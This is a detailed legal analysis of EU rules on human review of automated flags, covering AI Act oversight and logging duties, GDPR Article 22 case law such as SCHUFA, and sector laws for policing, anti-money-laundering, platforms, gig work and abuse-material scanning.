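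The exemption for retrospective searches looks large. It appears to cover the most obvious police use of face search, identifying an unknown person from a picture of them committing a crime. If British forces worked under the EU rule, many of their searches of custody photographs would probably need no authorisation. Police would need it mainly when they already had a suspect and wanted to trace that person through recorded footage.

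For both kinds of search, the Act forbids decisions based solely on the system's output if they have an adverse legal effect on a person. It does not specify what else the police need. An officer who compares the same two pictures and agrees with the software has added an opinion but no new evidence. To be safe, a force should look for corroboration, such as a witness or a phone record, before it arrests anyone.

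### Why the Act names automation bias but no remedy

According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find little in the legislative history to explain why it names only automation bias. The term was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021. In an opinion, the European Parliament warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, referred to experiments, and called for training and safe design, but the final recitals include none of this explanation.

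The Act still requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but it does not say how. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the weak wording may reflect the state of the science. Psychologists are still working out what causes automation bias in work with AI, and how it interacts with algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. The drafters avoided committing to a disputed remedy, but left providers and courts to guess what the duty involves.

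The risk is that providers will do no more than put a warning about automation bias in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this would not comply, because Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively", so a measure has to work. A provider could reply, with some justification, that it only has to enable awareness of the bias and cannot keep a tired case handler alert. Workload, fatigue, training and incentives all contribute to the bias, and the deployer controls them, yet Article 14 places the duty on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers must also address the causes within their control. This reading is sensible, but no court will have tested it before the high-risk rules apply.

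Enforcement would be difficult even then. A single wrong decision proves little, because attentive reviewers also make mistakes, and rerunning an agency's entire review process as an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of review and evidence such as time stamps that suggest a lapse of attention.

Sometimes people also disagree about the right answer. In their example, a provider of hiring software considers it a sign of unfairness if a minority group's selection rate is below 80% of the best-placed group's rate. The system picks three women out of ten and four men out of ten, a ratio of 75%. An overseer might reasonably decide that a difference of one person is not evidence of unfairness, and EU discrimination law does not require the overseer to follow the provider's statistic. If it is unclear whether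 the overseer was wrong to accept the result, then so is whether automation bias played a part.

Warnings can also make reviewers too distrustful of the system. A provider worried about fines has a reason to encourage doubt, and a benefits reviewer who doubts every flag will let real fraud through at the agency's expense. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may be designed to favor this kind of error because it leaves decisions to humans.

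Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act should require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. They chose standards because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. The European Parliament and Council did amend it a year later, but didn't change the wording on automation bias. Most of the standards are unfinished, so the proposal could still be adopted. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that legislators will be reluctant to make everyone test for the bias, given the cost. A large benefits agency could test for it cheaply by adding files with known answers to the queue.

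### Does Article 14 make decisions fairer?

In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) examine three things people hope human oversight will add to an automated decision: protection from discrimination, someone to hold accountable, and empathy. They conclude that the Act only partly secures them.

On discrimination, they object that the provider chooses most of the oversight measures before it knows where the system will run. A company that designs fraud software for ten countries cannot foresee which claimants in one city will look suspicious for innocent reasons. The agency using the software may know, but the Act does not require the two to work out the oversight measures together before the system goes live. Providers must monitor their systems after sale and can learn from deployers that way, but by then the system has already flagged people.

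Corrêa and colleagues call the individual overseers "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". Article 14 deals mostly with technical measures and contains little on how an organisation should arrange its work, so the case handler can end up being blamed. They interpret the deployer's freedom to organise oversight as including an obligation to define the overseers' tasks and test them first, though Article 26 does not state this explicitly.

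The Act does least to support empathy. The software may flag a claimant as a possible fraudster because she has changed address three times in a year, while a reviewer who telephones her may learn that she has left a violent partner. The Article 14 list covers only the reviewer's understanding of the system and power over it, so it does not require the reviewer to contact the claimant or look for facts that the system lacks. Explanations may even discourage reviewers from doing so. Corrêa and colleagues cite research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent, without thinking about the explanation's content.

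Corrêa and colleagues also acknowledge the deeper objection that people may fail to catch a machine's errors even when they have training, authority and time. Organisations often buy these systems because the software handles the task better than people do, and then expect people to supervise it. The researchers still consider oversight a crucial part of AI governance, though not a cure for a flawed system. The objection weakens any claim that a well-drafted Article 14 would be enough by itself.

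### Has the Commission explained the requirements?

Guidelines could fill many of these gaps. According to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to produce one set during 2026 on the high-risk requirements and another on the obligations of providers and deployers. Neither set appears to have come out by early December 2026. The draft guidelines of May 2026 are no substitute because they cover only which systems are high-risk, as Bollard, King and colleagues note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026).

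The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, invites comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft of the questionnaire that certain deployers will have to complete under Article 27. From 2 December 2027, these deployers must carry out the assessment before they start using a system, update it when the facts change and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Because the assessment must describe how the deployer implements oversight, an agency subject to it will at least have to put its arrangements in writing. The agency still decides how many flags one reviewer can properly handle in a day.

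## When does EU law forbid acting on a flag without human review?

A bank's payment-fraud software is not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act does not require an analyst to review a flag before the bank closes someone's account, but data protection law often does. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person made without meaningful human involvement. It has applied since May 2018 and covers systems whether or not they are high-risk. Police, banks, online platforms and gig-work companies are subject to further rules, some of which let the software act first and require human review only if someone complains.

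### What Article 22 prohibits

Verfassungsblog (2023) breaks Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must produce legal effects or significantly affect the person. Article 22 applies only if all three are met.

Whether EU law forbids acting on a flag without human review depends largely on how serious the effect is. A short hold on a transfer probably does not count as a significant decision, but closing the account or marking the customer as a fraudster probably does. The factors in guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 are whether a decision considerably affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes them from something. A hold could therefore become a significant decision if nobody reviews it, for example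 when it leaves a customer unable to pay the rent for two weeks.

A flag that only puts a case in a reviewer's queue is not normally a decision, but many systems do more than that. If benefits software suspends a payment whenever it flags a claim, the suspension is a decision, and a case handler who opens the file three weeks later took no part in it.

The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* explains. The article's wording, reproduced in Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice*, gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions, which a company could otherwise read as a right the person has to claim. The ruling helps people whom software has flagged, since many of them never find out that software was involved.

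### The exceptions, and why "legitimate interest" is not one

An organisation may take a solely automated decision with serious effects in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must provide the safeguards. The rules are tighter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, or biometric data used to identify someone. The organisation then needs safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

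Consent is a poor fit for detection because it must be freely given and customers can withdraw it, which fraudsters would be the most eager to do. Authorisation by law is a better fit, but only where such a law exists. A recital to the GDPR lists the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as something a law could authorise.

Many banks base their fraud monitoring on the GDPR's legitimate-interest clause, which lets an organisation process personal data for its legitimate interests if these outweigh the interests of the people concerned. The clause can permit a bank to calculate a fraud score, but Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, points out that it is not a "law" of the kind Article 22 refers to, so it cannot authorise a solely automated decision. A bank can therefore flag a customer lawfully but breach the GDPR if the same software then closes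 the account without human review.

A private company is therefore most likely to rely on the contract exception, which in practice lets it review flags on request instead of reviewing every one. In the earlier payment example, checking every flag took about 900 hours. If the bank reviewed a flag only when an innocent customer objected, and one in twenty did, it would need about 42 hours. The other 9,490 or so innocent payments would get no review. The customers who made them may not have known they could object, or may not have had the time.

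### What counts as meaningful involvement

An organisation can also stay outside Article 22 by having a person take the decision. The GDPR does not define how much that person has to do. The authorities' 2018 guidelines require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result does not count.

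The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this idea to fraud flags in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and it argued that a team of employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this argument, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had not shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic. Because the company must prove that the review was meaningful, it will struggle without evidence of what its reviewers did.

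The share of flags that reviewers uphold is easy to collect but is weak evidence on its own. In the bank example only about 8% of flags are correct, so a careful team should release roughly nine in ten. If the team upholds 95%, the software is making the decisions. The same 95% would be much less suspicious for a system whose flags are nearly always right. An organisation therefore has to know its precision (the share of flags that are correct) before it can use the uphold rate to defend itself, and a regulator needs both figures too.

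Article 14 of the AI Act concerns what a system enables a reviewer to do, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns what happened in the particular case. Meeting Article 14 may therefore not be enough to satisfy Article 22, for example when a system makes its flags easy to override but the reviewer never overrides one.

### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

Often one organisation raises a flag and another acts on it, so each can say that the other made the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

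A bank refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA for information about her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly outlined its method but did not disclose the weights, and maintained that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* reports that the regional data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

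The Court held that the score was itself a decision, provided the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the two passages central to the Court's argument. The first is that, according to the national court, a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The second is that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, having decided nothing, and the bank, which had to answer for the refusal, did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

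For detection systems, the ruling matters most where organisations share flags. For example, many banks might consult a fraud database whose operator calculates a risk score for each person. If the banks nearly always refuse people with a bad score, the operator is making automated decisions and needs one of the three exceptions. An exam-monitoring company could be in the same position if universities fail nearly every student it flags.

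The Court took the "almost all cases" finding from the German court and did not say what lower share would be enough. SCHUFA also ran its own scoring business with its own data. There is a weaker case for calling a software company the decision-maker if it only processes a bank's data on the bank's instructions, and the bank would normally answer for the result. The case also did not involve a reviewer inside the same organisation. Still, it would be odd if a bank could avoid Article 22 by placing an employee between the score and the refusal who follows the score as closely as OQ's bank did.

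Regulators have started to apply the ruling. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on scores about a complainant for use in automated decisions, unless the complainant consents. The Hamburg authority applied the same principles in a decision that year. The Austrian order protects only one complainant, but the agency would have to expect the same outcome if someone else complained.

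### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person may ask to know

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. The Court of Justice explained the quoted phrase in February 2025.

The case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). She was puzzled because her credit score was good. The agency declined to explain the calculation in detail, claiming a trade secret (Mondaq, *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*). An Austrian court found in a final decision that the agency had broken the GDPR. The court responsible for enforcing that decision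 did not know what information the agency had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU press release).

The Court held that the person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* says the person must be able to understand which of their personal data the organisation used, and how. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* adds that the explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Handing over the algorithm or a complicated formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. An organisation that claims a trade secret must show the material to the authority or court, which weighs the organisation's interests against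 the person's.

Suppose a bank's software closes an account by itself. After this ruling, the bank could not just tell the customer that the account had scored 87 against a threshold of 80. It would need to explain, for example, that the account was three weeks old, that eleven strangers had paid into it, that the money left within minutes each time, and that the system would not have closed a year-old account with the same activity. An honest customer could then respond, perhaps by explaining that the strangers were buying tickets to a school play.

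The GDPR guarantees this information only for solely automated decisions. If a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, the customer may lose the best explanation the GDPR offers, even if the reviewer relied heavily on the score. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap with a separate right to an explanation, but it covers only certain high-risk systems, which do not include payment-fraud software.

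### Where the proposed change to Article 22 stands

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in the same package as its changes to the AI Act. The AI Act changes became law in July 2026, but the data protection changes have not, so the original wording of Article 22 still applies.

The Commission's draft would have replaced the right with a statement that solely automated decisions are allowed, but only in the three situations above. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this turned a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also objected to a change that would let an automated decision count as "necessary" under the contract exception even if a person could have made it.

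The second change would matter more for flags. Under either version, a decision that fits none of the three situations is unlawful, although courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read conditions on a permission less strictly. The change to the necessity test, however, could decide real cases. Today, a bank that has seconds to stop an instant payment can argue fairly easily that no person could review it in time. The bank would find this harder to argue about closing the account the next morning, because an analyst would have had all night to review the case. Under the proposed test, the analyst's availability would no longer count against the bank.

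The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the change in its first draft, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted with approval. By April 2026 a new draft had restored an amendment, accepting the substance of the Commission's change while keeping the protective wording. The draft's explanatory note, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that retains the prohibition and its three exceptions but moves the new reading of "necessary" into a recital. Recitals guide courts on what an article means but cannot override it.

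The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June draft of its negotiating position, kept that recital and added a small limit. If several automated methods work equally well, the organisation should choose the least intrusive. People could still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate only after that, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Members of the Parliament have a lot to get through first, as the privacy group noyb's *Ranking*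 analysed over 1,000 amendments to the data protection and e-privacy parts of the package. An organisation that redesigns its reviews around the looser test now is taking a risk, because the test may not pass.

### Air passengers: review before the police hear of a match

The GDPR does not cover what police and similar authorities do to fight crime. The leading ruling in that area is Ligue des droits humains, the Court of Justice's June 2022 judgment on the mass screening of air passengers.

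Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software checks every passenger against police databases and a set of predetermined criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights league challenged the national law implementing the directive, and the Belgian Constitutional Court asked whether the directive was valid.

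The Court upheld the directive, but only on a strict reading. It was troubled by the error rate. In 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of six people the software had picked out were wrong matches. Such a system is tolerable, if at all, because somebody checks each match before it does damage. The directive already required staff at the unit to review every match individually before passing it to the police. The Court specified that staff must use clear and objective review criteria, check that the match is not discriminatory, and document what they do. Where the reviewer and the software disagree, the police should give preference to the reviewer.

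The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or their weights, without human intervention, partly because a passenger cannot effectively challenge a match in court if nobody can work out why the program produced it. A model that engineers train once and then freeze does not change its own criteria, so the ban as worded may not cover it. But such a model can be just as opaque, and an authority that used one would struggle to answer the Court's concern about effective challenge.

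A passenger must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the software work to decide whether to go to court, but need not see the criteria at that stage. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and all the evidence. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake.

The ruling interprets one directive and does not bind banks or social networks. But its reasoning extends beyond air travel, because the Court made individual review part of the reason a state may lawfully screen whole populations for something rare.

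### The sector rules compared

Five other laws decide when a person has to look at a flag. They differ a good deal on timing.

| Field and law | Applies from | When a person must review | Who reviews | What the flagged person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing: Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | May 2018, through national law | Before a seriously adverse decision; on request if a law permits automation | The authority responsible for the data | Human intervention |
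| Money laundering: Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, Article 76 | 10 July 2027 | As part of the decision to accept, refuse or drop a customer | Someone at the bank or other firm; no stated qualifications | An explanation and a way to challenge the decision, except over a suspicion report |
| Online content: Digital Services Act, Articles 17 and 20 | 17 February 2024 | After removal, if the user complains | Qualified staff, who supervise the complaint decision | Reasons, a free complaint, an outside dispute body |
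| Gig work: Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Before an account suspension; on request for other important decisions | A human being; competent staff with power to override | An explanation, written reasons, a reply within two weeks |
| Child abuse material in private messages: Regulation 2021/1232 | August 2021, with expiry set for 3 April 2026 | Before a report of new material or grooming | The service's own staff | A complaint procedure and information on redress |

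### Police decisions

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive resembles Article 22 of the GDPR but has a single exception. Police need an EU or national law that authorises the automated decision and gives the person at least a right to human intervention, and they cannot rely on consent or a contract instead.

An arrest has an adverse legal effect, so an officer may not arrest someone based solely on a face match unless a law permits it. This prohibition is easy to satisfy on paper because the officer is human, but it has practical effect only if the officer does more than follow the result shown on the phone. The AI Act's rule on biometric matches leaves the same gap.

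The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnicity, and no national law can authorise it. The ban may not cover face-search software that produces far more false positives for some ethnic groups than others, because comparing a face with a database is not obviously profiling.

A suspect can demand less information than a bank customer. The directive gives people access to their data, subject to restrictions, but the information they may see does not include the logic behind an automated decision. A person flagged by police software therefore has a right to ask for a human, but would have to go to court to learn how the software works.

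### Money laundering

The Anti-Money LaunderingRegulation will apply directly to banks and many other businesses, without national legislation. Article 76 expressly allows them to make decisions by automated means, including AI, on three conditions. They may only feed the system data from their customer checks. Certain decisions need meaningful human intervention to make sure they are accurate and appropriate. The customer must be able to get an explanation and challenge the outcome.

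The article requires human involvement in decisions to start, refuse or end a business relationship, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to make the checks on a customer stricter or lighter. It does not state outright that the person must act first. But the purpose is to ensure that the decision is right, so a review weeks after the bank had closed the account would be difficult to defend.

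The list does not mention blocking or delaying a single transfer by an existing customer, which is the main task of most monitoring software. A bank could read Article 76 as the legal authorisation that the GDPR requires, and let software hold such transfers without an analyst, so long as the customer can get an explanation and challenge the hold. The number of alerts makes this reading attractive, but a court might still object if a hold lasted long enough to ruin someone's business.

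Reports of suspicion to the authorities are also an exception. To preserve secrecy, the customer may not demand an explanation of these reports or complain about them. Until July 2027, banks work under Article 22 of the GDPR and the national laws that implement earlier anti-money-laundering directives.

### Removing online content

The Digital Services Act lets platforms use software to remove a flagged post immediately, without human review. Large platforms probably could not cope with a stricter rule, given how much people post.

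The user's protections apply after the decision to restrict content. A hosting service must send the user a statement of reasons by the time the restriction takes effect, disclosing whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. The user then has six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decision. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to court or to a certified dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform.

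"Supervise" is a weaker word than "decide", and it appears to allow software to draft the answer to every complaint while an employee approves the answers in batches. The complaint system also doesn't help users of the smallest platforms, because micro and small enterprises are exempt from it, though they must still give reasons.

The Digital Services Act does not displace the GDPR, so a platform has to comply with both. Taking down one holiday photo is unlikely to affect anyone significantly, but closing the account of someone who earns a living on the platform very likely does. Article 22 of the GDPR then requires either meaningful human involvement in the decision or one of three exceptions. A company that automates both actions because the Digital Services Act seems to allow it could therefore breach the GDPR when it closes the account.

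### Suspending gig workers

Delivery and taxi platforms use software to flag workers who may be faking trips, sharing accounts or refusing too many jobs. Under the Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm, even if the worker has consented to automated decisions or the contract allows them.

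The directive also makes the rule harder to evade. Platforms must assign enough staff to oversee their automated systems. Those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and platforms may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how the systems affect workers. The directive bans some monitoring entirely, including attempts to infer a worker's emotional state and the collection of private conversations.

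For less drastic decisions, human involvement comes later. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must provide a contact person to discuss it with. For the most important decisions, including suspension and refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

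The Uber drivers in Amsterdam had to prove that Article 22, the general rule on automated decisions, covered their case. Under the directive, a driver could start from the rule that a person must take the decision. But a directive takes effect through national law, which countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass. In a country that is late, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on Article 22.

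### Child abuse material in private messages

EU law protects the confidentiality of private messages, so a messaging or email service needs special permission to scan them for child sexual abuse material. Regulation 2021/1232 temporarily permitted voluntary scanning, and the European Parliament and Council extended it once, to 3 April 2026. A service that still relies on the regulation should first confirm that a further extension or a permanent law is in force. If neither is, the general confidentiality rules apply again, and the service needs its users' consent or another legal basis to scan.

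Under the 2021 regulation, the need for human review depends on what the software has found. To detect known images, the software compares a digital fingerprint of each file with a list of images that people have already judged to be illegal. A match can go straight to the police or to a child protection organisation. Other software estimates whether an unknown image shows abuse, or whether an adult is grooming a child in a chat, and a person must confirm those flags before they go to either.

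The distinction between known and new images makes sense because a person reviewed the known image before the software flagged it, while no one has checked the software's guess about a new family photo from the beach. But that earlier review only established what the image shows, not why it is in a particular person's messages. The software cannot distinguish someone who received it unasked in a group chat from someone who went looking for it.

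The confirmation rule covers only the report, so a service can block a user's account on an unconfirmed flag. If it does, it must tell the user how to complain to the service, to the supervisory authority and to a court. A user who has lost their email, photos and contacts all at once may have a better argument under Article 22 of the GDPR, because it is hard to call such a block insignificant.

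## What must be recorded, and for how long?

Uber lost its case in Amsterdam because it could not show that its reviewers had done much more than approve what the software had flagged. The EU AI Act should make such evidence easier to find for high-risk systems. From December 2027 at the earliest, these systems must log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. But the Act does not clearly require anyone to record why a reviewer accepted or rejected a flag, so an organisation can comply and still be unable to explain a decision.

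### What a high-risk system must log

Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Digital Omnibus did not change the article. The system must be able to record events that are relevant to three purposes. For software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud, they might work like this:

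- Identifying risks and substantial modifications, meaning unplanned changes that affect the system's compliance or alter its purpose. The logs might show that the share of claims flagged doubled on the day of an update.
- Helping the provider monitor its product after sale. Logs from ten agencies might show that the software flags far more students in one country than in the others.
- Helping the deployer monitor the system in use. The agency could count flags week by week and notice a sudden rise.

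All three purposes concern the system's behaviour. None is to help a claimant contest a flag, which may explain why the article does so little for claimants.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, the provider decides which events are relevant. A provider of benefit-fraud software might log every score but not who reviewed the flag or what they decided. A market surveillance authority could argue that the log must include overrides, because frequent overrides are an obvious sign of a faulty system. That is a good argument, but the wording of Article 12 leaves the question open.

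### A sample record of one face match

For remote biometric identification, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

Suppose a man robs a pharmacy in March 2028, and the police compare a still from the shop's camera with their custody photographs. The country has not exempted its police from the rule that two people must separately verify a match. A full record of the search might look like this:

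| Entry | Content | Part of the legal minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Period of use | 9 March 2028, 10:14:07 to 10:16:32 | Yes |
| Database searched | Regional custody photographs, as of 8 March 2028 | Yes |
| Input that led to the match | Still from pharmacy camera 2, 7 March 2028, 21:48:15 | Yes |
| People who verified the match | M. Keller (staff no. 4471) and A. Novak (staff no. 2093) | Yes |
| Candidate returned | Custody photograph 118204 | No |
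| Score and threshold | 0.71 against a threshold of 0.64 | No |
| Software version | 6.3.1 | No |
| Keller's review | 10:21 to 10:27. Confirmed: same scar above left eyebrow | No |
| Novak's review | 11:02 to 11:09, without seeing Keller's answer. Confirmed: ears match, jaw unclear | No |
| What followed | Phone records placed the suspect near the shop; arrest on 11 March | No |

The minimum covers the picture the police put into the system but not the photograph it returned, so on a literal reading the log need not show whom the software picked out. A provider could hardly claim that such a log lets anyone monitor the system, so the general rule in Article 12 probably requires the log to record the candidate too. The minimum also includes the names of Keller and Novak, but not what either concluded or why.

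With live cameras, one period of use can cover thousands of faces. If the Croydon deployment had fallen under the EU rule, the minimum log would have contained one start time, one end time and the images behind nine alerts. The police would not have had to log the other 7,700 or so faces. This protects passers-by, but it also means nobody could use the log to find out how many wanted people the cameras missed.

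### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control. If a benefits agency runs the software on its own servers, the agency will hold the logs and the provider may have none. If the provider runs it as an online service, the provider may hold the scores while the reviewers' decisions are in the agency's case files. The Act does not require the two to combine their records, so matching a score with the decision that followed may take some work.

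The provider's instructions must describe, where relevant, how a deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. Article 26(6) covers only logs the system has generated, so a deployer that switched logging off would have nothing to keep. The deployer would probably still be in breach, because deployers must follow the instructions and monitor the system.

The logs must be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Data protection law in particular may require earlier deletion. Banks and other financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

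Six months is a short time to keep logs of a decision that people can contest. The police in the pharmacy case could delete the log on 9 September 2028, quite possibly before a trial. An agency whose claimants have a year to appeal should keep its logs for at least a year, since a shorter period would hardly be appropriate to the purpose. But the Act does not link the period to appeals, and an agency that wants to save money or delete personal data early may settle on six months.

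The documents about the system's design last much longer. The provider must keep them available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market:

- the technical documentation, which describes the system and how it meets the Act's requirements;
- the documentation of its quality management system;
- any decisions by an outside assessment body, and any changes that body approved;
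- the declaration that the system complies with EU law.

Small companies could already submit simplified technical documentation, and the Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. Each member state must arrange for the documents to stay available if a provider goes bankrupt. Importers must also keep the instructions for use, the declaration and any certificate for ten years.

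In 2037, an authority could therefore read how a 2027 face search system was supposed to work, long after the police had deleted all records of their searches.

### What regulators can see

Under Article 21, an authority can make a reasoned request for access to the logs a provider controls and for the documents that show the system complies. The authority must keep this material confidential. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU and authorize it to supply the same material.

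An authority cannot use Article 21 to get logs that only the deployer has, so it has to rely on the deployer's general duty to cooperate. These provisions also do not let the flagged person see the logs, though a court may order their disclosure.

When the police search recorded material for a face, they must also record each use of the system in the relevant police file. They must show this record to the market surveillance and data protection authorities on request, leaving out sensitive operational data. The rule applies "regardless of the purpose or deployer", which is odd because some deployers, such as stadium operators, have no police files. Police forces must report on their use of these systems every year.

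For a suspect, the police file may be more useful than the log. Under national rules, criminal files are often kept well beyond six months, and an officer can use the file to record reasons that the software has no field for. But the Act requires only that the police document the use, so an entry reading "face search, one match, confirmed" would arguably be enough.

### How other EU laws treat records

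Some of the Act's gaps matter less where another law already requires a record.

Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires police systems to log when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must show the date, the time and the justification, and as far as possible who consulted or disclosed the data and who received it. Member states could give some older systems extra time to comply, but the last possible extension ended on 6 May 2026.

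This kind of log is useful for catching an officer who looks up a former partner. In the pharmacy case, it would show that Keller opened the suspect's custody record because of a robbery inquiry, but not why she thought the faces matched. The directive sets no retention period, so national law must set one.

The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, comes closest to requiring an audit trail. When a firm assesses whether a customer's activity is suspicious, it must keep a record of the information it considered and the result, even if it decides not to report anything. It must keep these records for five years after the customer relationship ends, and an authority can require up to five more in particular cases.

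The duty to record dismissed suspicions matters because reviewers dismiss most alerts. A regulator that saw only the reports a bank had sent could not tell whether its analysts were dismissing good leads. The software that raises these alerts is not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's logging duties do not cover it. Even so, the bank's reviewers will have to explain their decisions more fully than reviewers of benefit claims, whose software is high-risk.

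The Digital Services Act relies on publication. The statement of reasons that a platform sends a user must give the facts and the rule behind the decision, as well as the role of software. Online platforms, except micro and small ones, must also send each statement, stripped of personal data, to a public European Commission database. The database has separate fields for automated detection and automated decisions, so anyone can count how often a platform reports that software decided alone. But the platforms fill in those fields themselves, and a statement cannot show whether the removal was right. The law also requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools in their transparency reports.

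| Record | Who keeps or publishes it | How long | Does it include human reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs | Provider and deployer, each for logs under its control | At least six months | Not expressly |
| AI Act technical documentation | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market | No, it covers the design |
| Police data logs | The police authority | National law decides | Only the reason for looking up or sharing data |
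| Money-laundering assessments | The bank or other firm | Five years after the relationship ends, sometimes up to ten | Yes, what the firm considered and concluded |
| Statements of reasons | The platform sends them to the user and the public database | No set period for the platform's own copy | The facts and the rule, but not necessarily a person's reasoning |

### Can a lawful log reconstruct a decision?

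An outsider with only the four compulsory entries from the pharmacy search could establish when the search took place, which picture the police used and who checked the result. The outsider might not be able to establish whether Keller and Novak had verified the match separately, which is a condition for acting on it.

*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test for whether a record can prove a fact. The record must identify events in terms that match the legal category, and it must contain the relation between events on which that fact depends, for example that one piece of information came from another or that a person had authority at a particular moment.

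A log showing that user 4471 pressed "confirm" at 10:27 and user 2093 pressed it at 11:09 does not prove separate verification, even if nobody has tampered with the log. The reader also needs to know that both users were trained and authorised to verify matches, and that the second had not seen the first one's answer. If the reader can look up the two officers' training, the sample record above shows separate verification, because it notes that Novak worked without seeing Keller's conclusion.

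One of Janssen's examples is whether a human was able to intervene. A plain log shows when the system acted, but not whether anybody then had the authority and time to stop it. This matters for Article 14 because an organisation could have a complete log of its system's actions and still have no evidence that oversight was possible.

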